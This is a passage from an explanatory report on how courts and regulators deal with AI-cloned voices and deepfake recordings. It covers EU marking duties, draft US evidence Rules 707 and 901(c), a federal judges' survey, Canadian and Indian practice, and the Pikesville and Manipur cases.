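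The dates changed in 2026, when the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the European Parliament approved it on 16 June, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July.

| System | Date from which it must mark its output |
|---|---|
| Placed on the EU market on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

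The extension applied only to this duty, and the Act's other transparency duties kept their original date, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. One of these requires people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Another firm, Cobalt, adds that nobody has to mark material that was in circulation before 2 August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible. The Commission published guidelines on 20 July, and there is also a voluntary code of practice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

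The date of the alleged recording now affects how much an examiner can infer from a missing mark. A clone made in September 2026 with a service that launched in 2025 could lawfully carry no mark. From 2 December the same service has to add one, so a missing mark should gradually become better evidence that no mainstream European service was used. It will remain poor evidence against the use of a downloaded model, because a forger who runs the model at home can skip the marking if it is a separate step after synthesis.

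From 1 January 2028, California will require manufacturers of new devices sold there that capture photos, video or audio to let users embed provenance data in what they record.

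## How have courts and investigators dealt with recordings said to be AI-generated?

Few disputed recordings carry a signature or watermark, so judges mostly rely on witnesses, device records and sometimes an expert, under rules that predate voice cloning. American courts set a low bar for letting a jury hear a recording. The federal judiciary has drafted a stricter standard for suspected deepfakes but has put off proposing it, partly because few judges report having encountered the problem.

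### What it takes to play a recording to an American jury

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party that offers a recording must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the recording is probably genuine and, if so, leaves the question to the jury. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). This standard is less demanding than the seven conditions in *McKeever*.

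In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia, a federal court required little evidence to accept a disputed recording of a telephone conversation. The defendant said the voice was a deepfake of his, according to case summaries by Daniel Capra, reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, in the committee's May 2026 agenda book. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a person who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Capra objects that clones fool people who know the speaker's voice, and the listening experiments described earlier support him.

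In *United States v. Martinez*, in California, the defendant said that AI had produced or altered wiretap recordings and asked to inspect the original equipment, which might have confirmed or refuted his claim. The judge refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings by showing that its process gave accurate results, and that the defendant could still argue fabrication to the jury. Capra dislikes this outcome too, because it lets an unsupported allegation reach the jury.

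State courts have reached opposite results on recordings said to be AI-generated. In February 2026 New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that a family court should not have relied on videos said to show an adult abusing a child. The rooms in the videos matched the real home, but the majority reasoned that forgers build fakes from genuine details. By the same reasoning, a caller's mention of the right street would not show that the voice is real. Judge Singas, dissenting, feared that anyone could now demand expert proof by claiming that a recording is a deepfake. An Iowa appeals court admitted a similar video in *State v. Amyda* because the defendant had pointed to no evidence that it was artificial.

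### Expert methods

Rule 702 applies a stricter test to expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. An examiner who reports a detector's score should therefore expect questions about how often the detector errs on recordings like the disputed one.

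In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino said that someone had inserted speech he never uttered into police and casino footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The casino's analyst said the files were authentic "to a high degree of professional certainty", a police administrator swore that his department could not add material, and the judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration. The man offered no rebuttal. He may well have been wrong, but SWGDE tells examiners to avoid the kind of wording the analyst used, and nobody seems to have asked what the analyst's tests would have shown if the speech had been synthetic.

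Rule 702 governs witnesses, so someone with no training could upload a call to a detection website and offer the printout without meeting the rule's reliability requirements. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to apply those requirements to AI output offered without an expert. The revised draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances it allows other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

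The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether the training data suit the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access it. The detector that labelled most genuine Russian audiobooks as fake would fail the first test in a case about a Russian call. Many commercial detectors would have difficulty meeting the access criterion.

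Rule 707 has stalled. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary, records that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the deadline, three supported the rule without qualification, 27 called for revisions and 27 opposed it. Critics thought the published wording, "machine-generated evidence", covered too much, or feared the rule would let parties present AI output without an expert. The committee narrowed the text to artificial intelligence in May 2026 but did not publish it again.

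### Draft Rule 901(c)

Under the committee's working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), a party that says generative AI fabricated an item must first present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. If it does, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

| Situation | Current Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent merely says "deepfake" | The jury hears the recording if it could reasonably find it genuine | No change |
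| The opponent offers real evidence of fabrication | No change in the test | The judge must find the recording more likely than not authentic |
| A witness recognises the voice | Usually enough | Ordinarily not enough once the opponent has offered real evidence |

A recording that a detector flags could still meet the higher standard. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability of a clone at 20 per cent before the test, and a flag is 3.25 times as probable for a clone as for a genuine call. The flag raises the probability of a clone to about 45 per cent, and the recording is still admitted.

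Much depends on how much evidence is needed to open the inquiry. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could make the initial showing if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested that the item's origin on a particular device, or its place among other genuine items, might be enough. Furman thought a sworn statement might be enough, such as one from a defendant who denies being the person in a video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient and that a claim alone would not shift the burden.

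For voice recordings, the initial showing is the hardest part of the draft. A person whose voice has been cloned may at first have only his sworn denial to offer. If that is enough, a dishonest speaker can also deny a real recording, but if it isn't, the victim needs evidence from the phone or account that produced the recording, which the other side often controls. The draft would work better if courts allowed limited access to the device before ruling on the initial showing, which the *Martinez* court declined to do.

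### What federal judges have seen

The Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, surveyed judges in January 2026 about challenges to images, video or audio as deepfakes. Of the 931 judges who responded (45 per cent), only 15 had encountered such a challenge. In 2024 and 2025, ten of them had one challenge, one had two, and four had three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Thirteen of the 15 were district or magistrate judges, and nine of those 13 had encountered challenges only in civil cases.

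| Question | Judges who had met a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Required, or would require, an initial showing by the challenger | 8 of 17 | 745 of 905 (82%) |
| Want the authenticity rules amended | 5 of 15 | 487 of 889 (55%) |

(The 17 include two judges who skipped the question about whether they had met a challenge.)

The judges with experience were less supportive of a new rule, but there were only 15 of them, so two or three different answers would change that result. Most of the inexperienced judges already favour the first step of Rule 901(c). When 679 of them described the showing they would want, 42 per cent mentioned minimal evidence such as an affidavit, 35 per cent a reasoned argument, and only 3 per cent an expert.

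The survey counted challenges, so it is a poor measure of how many fakes reach court. One judge described an informant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after giving the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government dropped the case against that person without explanation, and the docket contains no ruling on the evidence, so a search of published decisions for deepfakes would have missed it.

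The fakes that judges catch may be the crude ones. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California judge compared two video statements with another recording of the same woman and noticed differences in accent, cadence and pauses, much as a phonetician might. The speech was monotone and the lips did not match the words. Capra called the deepfake apparently one of the worst ever. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' whole case as a sanction, but remained suspicious of other exhibits and said that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

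### The decision to wait

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish Rule 901(c) for comment. Its main stated reason was the small number of known cases, including the survey's 15. Some members argued that courts have long dealt with forged signatures and that presenting a deepfake is already a crime. Shapiro feared that the rule would encourage deepfake claims and force the government to hire experts routinely. The federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the rule. Furman pointed out that fake audio and video are now easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to a jury.

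The survey supports the view that challenges are rare, but it cannot show that undetected fakes are rare, and existing law has only the low standard for dealing with *Burnley*. Even if the committee had published it in the summer of 2026, the draft could not have taken effect before December 2028, and waiting adds a year. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) likewise put Rule 707 more than three years away.

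The committee instead arranged a conference for October with technical experts and litigators. Its purpose is to decide whether either rule is necessary and how to make it workable, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from the advocacy group LCJ. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge American courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). A rule that depends on expert detection will not help much if a leading developer doubts that a reliable test exists, but Rule 901(c) also allows proof from devices and witnesses. The drafts have not become law, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

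### Canada and India

Canada's judges have issued guidance on deepfake evidence rather than adopt a new burden of proof. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reported its release in October. The criminal lawyer Kyla Lee explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that the guidance does not bind courts. It tells judges to use existing tools, such as authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination, and not to accept a deepfake claim just because the technology exists or dismiss one without considering it. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

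Ontario may go further in civil cases. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November.

In India, Section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence statute in force since July 2024, requires a certificate with an electronic record. The party and an expert each complete part of the certificate, which records the file's hash. A recording of an AI-cloned voice can still have a valid certificate.

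### Pikesville: a clone traced through an email account

In January 2024 a recording spread through Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, in which a voice that sounded like the principal, Eric Eiswert, made racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert denied making them, and his union's representative said the recording was AI-generated. He went on leave and received threats. In April, Baltimore County police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and accused him of making the recording.

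According to the police, a forensic analyst under contract to the FBI found traces of AI-generated content and of later human editing that added background noise. A second analyst, at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that someone had manipulated the recording and spliced several recordings together. Both opinions indicate tampering, but only the first points specifically to synthesis, since splices and added noise also occur in ordinary edits. Neither analyst could say who had made the file.

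Other evidence linked Darien to the recording. Staff had received it by email, and investigators traced the sender's account to Darien through its records. The school system's network logs showed that he had searched for OpenAI's tools. He also had a motive, because Eiswert had been looking into his use of school money. This evidence would not have been enough without some reason to think the recording was fake, because a person can also email a genuine recording from an anonymous account.

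In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disrupting school operations and was sentenced to four months in jail. In an Alford plea, the defendant does not admit guilt but accepts that the prosecution has enough evidence to convict. Because there was no trial, no court tested the analysts' methods or asked for their error rates. Their findings are best treated as expert claims that fit the other evidence well. The case does not show that the same analysis would succeed without an email account to trace.

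### Manipur: laboratories that answered different questions

The tapes attributed to N. Biren Singh concern the ethnic violence that began in Manipur in May 2023, while he was chief minister. His opponents say they record him implicating himself in the violence at a closed-door meeting. When the tapes became public in 2024, the state government called them doctored. An organisation representing the Kukis, one of the communities in the conflict, then asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation.

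The petitioners took the audio to Truth Labs, a private laboratory and the source of the "93 per cent match" their lawyer cited. The court sought a government laboratory's report in early 2025 and later turned to the National Forensic Sciences University, which reported signs of tampering and did not consider the clips fit for voice comparison. The university's later work on longer versions produced the findings of truncation and 41 alterations.

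One laboratory reported on editing and the other on the speaker, so the real disagreement is over whether the material was good enough for voice comparison. The "93 per cent match" does not settle this, because a percentage is not a likelihood ratio.

If the university is right, signal analysis has established that the 48-minute clip is not a complete original. That undermines any claim that the clip is the whole conversation, but it does not show that the incriminating words are fake. The court needs to know where each alteration falls, because one replaced sentence would matter more than 41 harmless pauses. Examiners can check the clip passage by passage against the recording of two hours and 26 minutes, but the same doubts then apply to the longer file.

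Evidence from outside the recording could establish more than analysis of the audio. The person who made the recording could explain the gaps under oath, the device might hold the original version, and people said to have been at the meeting could say whether it took place and what Singh said. In the Pikesville case, investigators could trace an account back to a suspect. In the Manipur case, the argument has centred on copies, and neither a voice match nor a count of alterations can make up for the file's missing history.

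### The liar's dividend

When people know that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. It also hurt Eiswert, because his truthful denial sounded like a false one until the police found evidence to support it.

Nobody has a good measure of how often people falsely claim that genuine recordings are AI-generated. The 24 to 28 challenges in the federal survey are an upper limit on the false claims those 15 judges saw in two years, since some of the challenged items may have been fake. Capra's summaries include several claims with little or no support, such as those in *DeMissie* and *Amyda*, and *Medow* is a Canadian example. But Capra was looking for cases that mention deepfakes, so the proportion of unsupported claims among them can't be applied to recordings in general. Cases also settle, and some people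 may deny a recording to the press but never repeat the claim in court, where they would face questions about it.

Judges can sometimes stop parties from claiming without any basis that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson*, cited in the note to draft Rule 901(c), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected it to the defendant's own messages. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a court overturned a judgment after defence counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In *Amyda*, though, the defendant was able to argue at trial, without any evidence, that the video was fake. Jurors may be receptive to such arguments, because players in Müller and Choong's listening game often mistook genuine clips for fakes.

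A baseless claim that a recording is AI-generated can take time and effort to reject. In *DeMissie*, it took two sworn statements and the judge's own viewing of the footage. This favours requiring some evidence before an inquiry begins, provided that courts do not set the requirement so high that a real victim of a faked recording, like Eiswert, cannot meet it.
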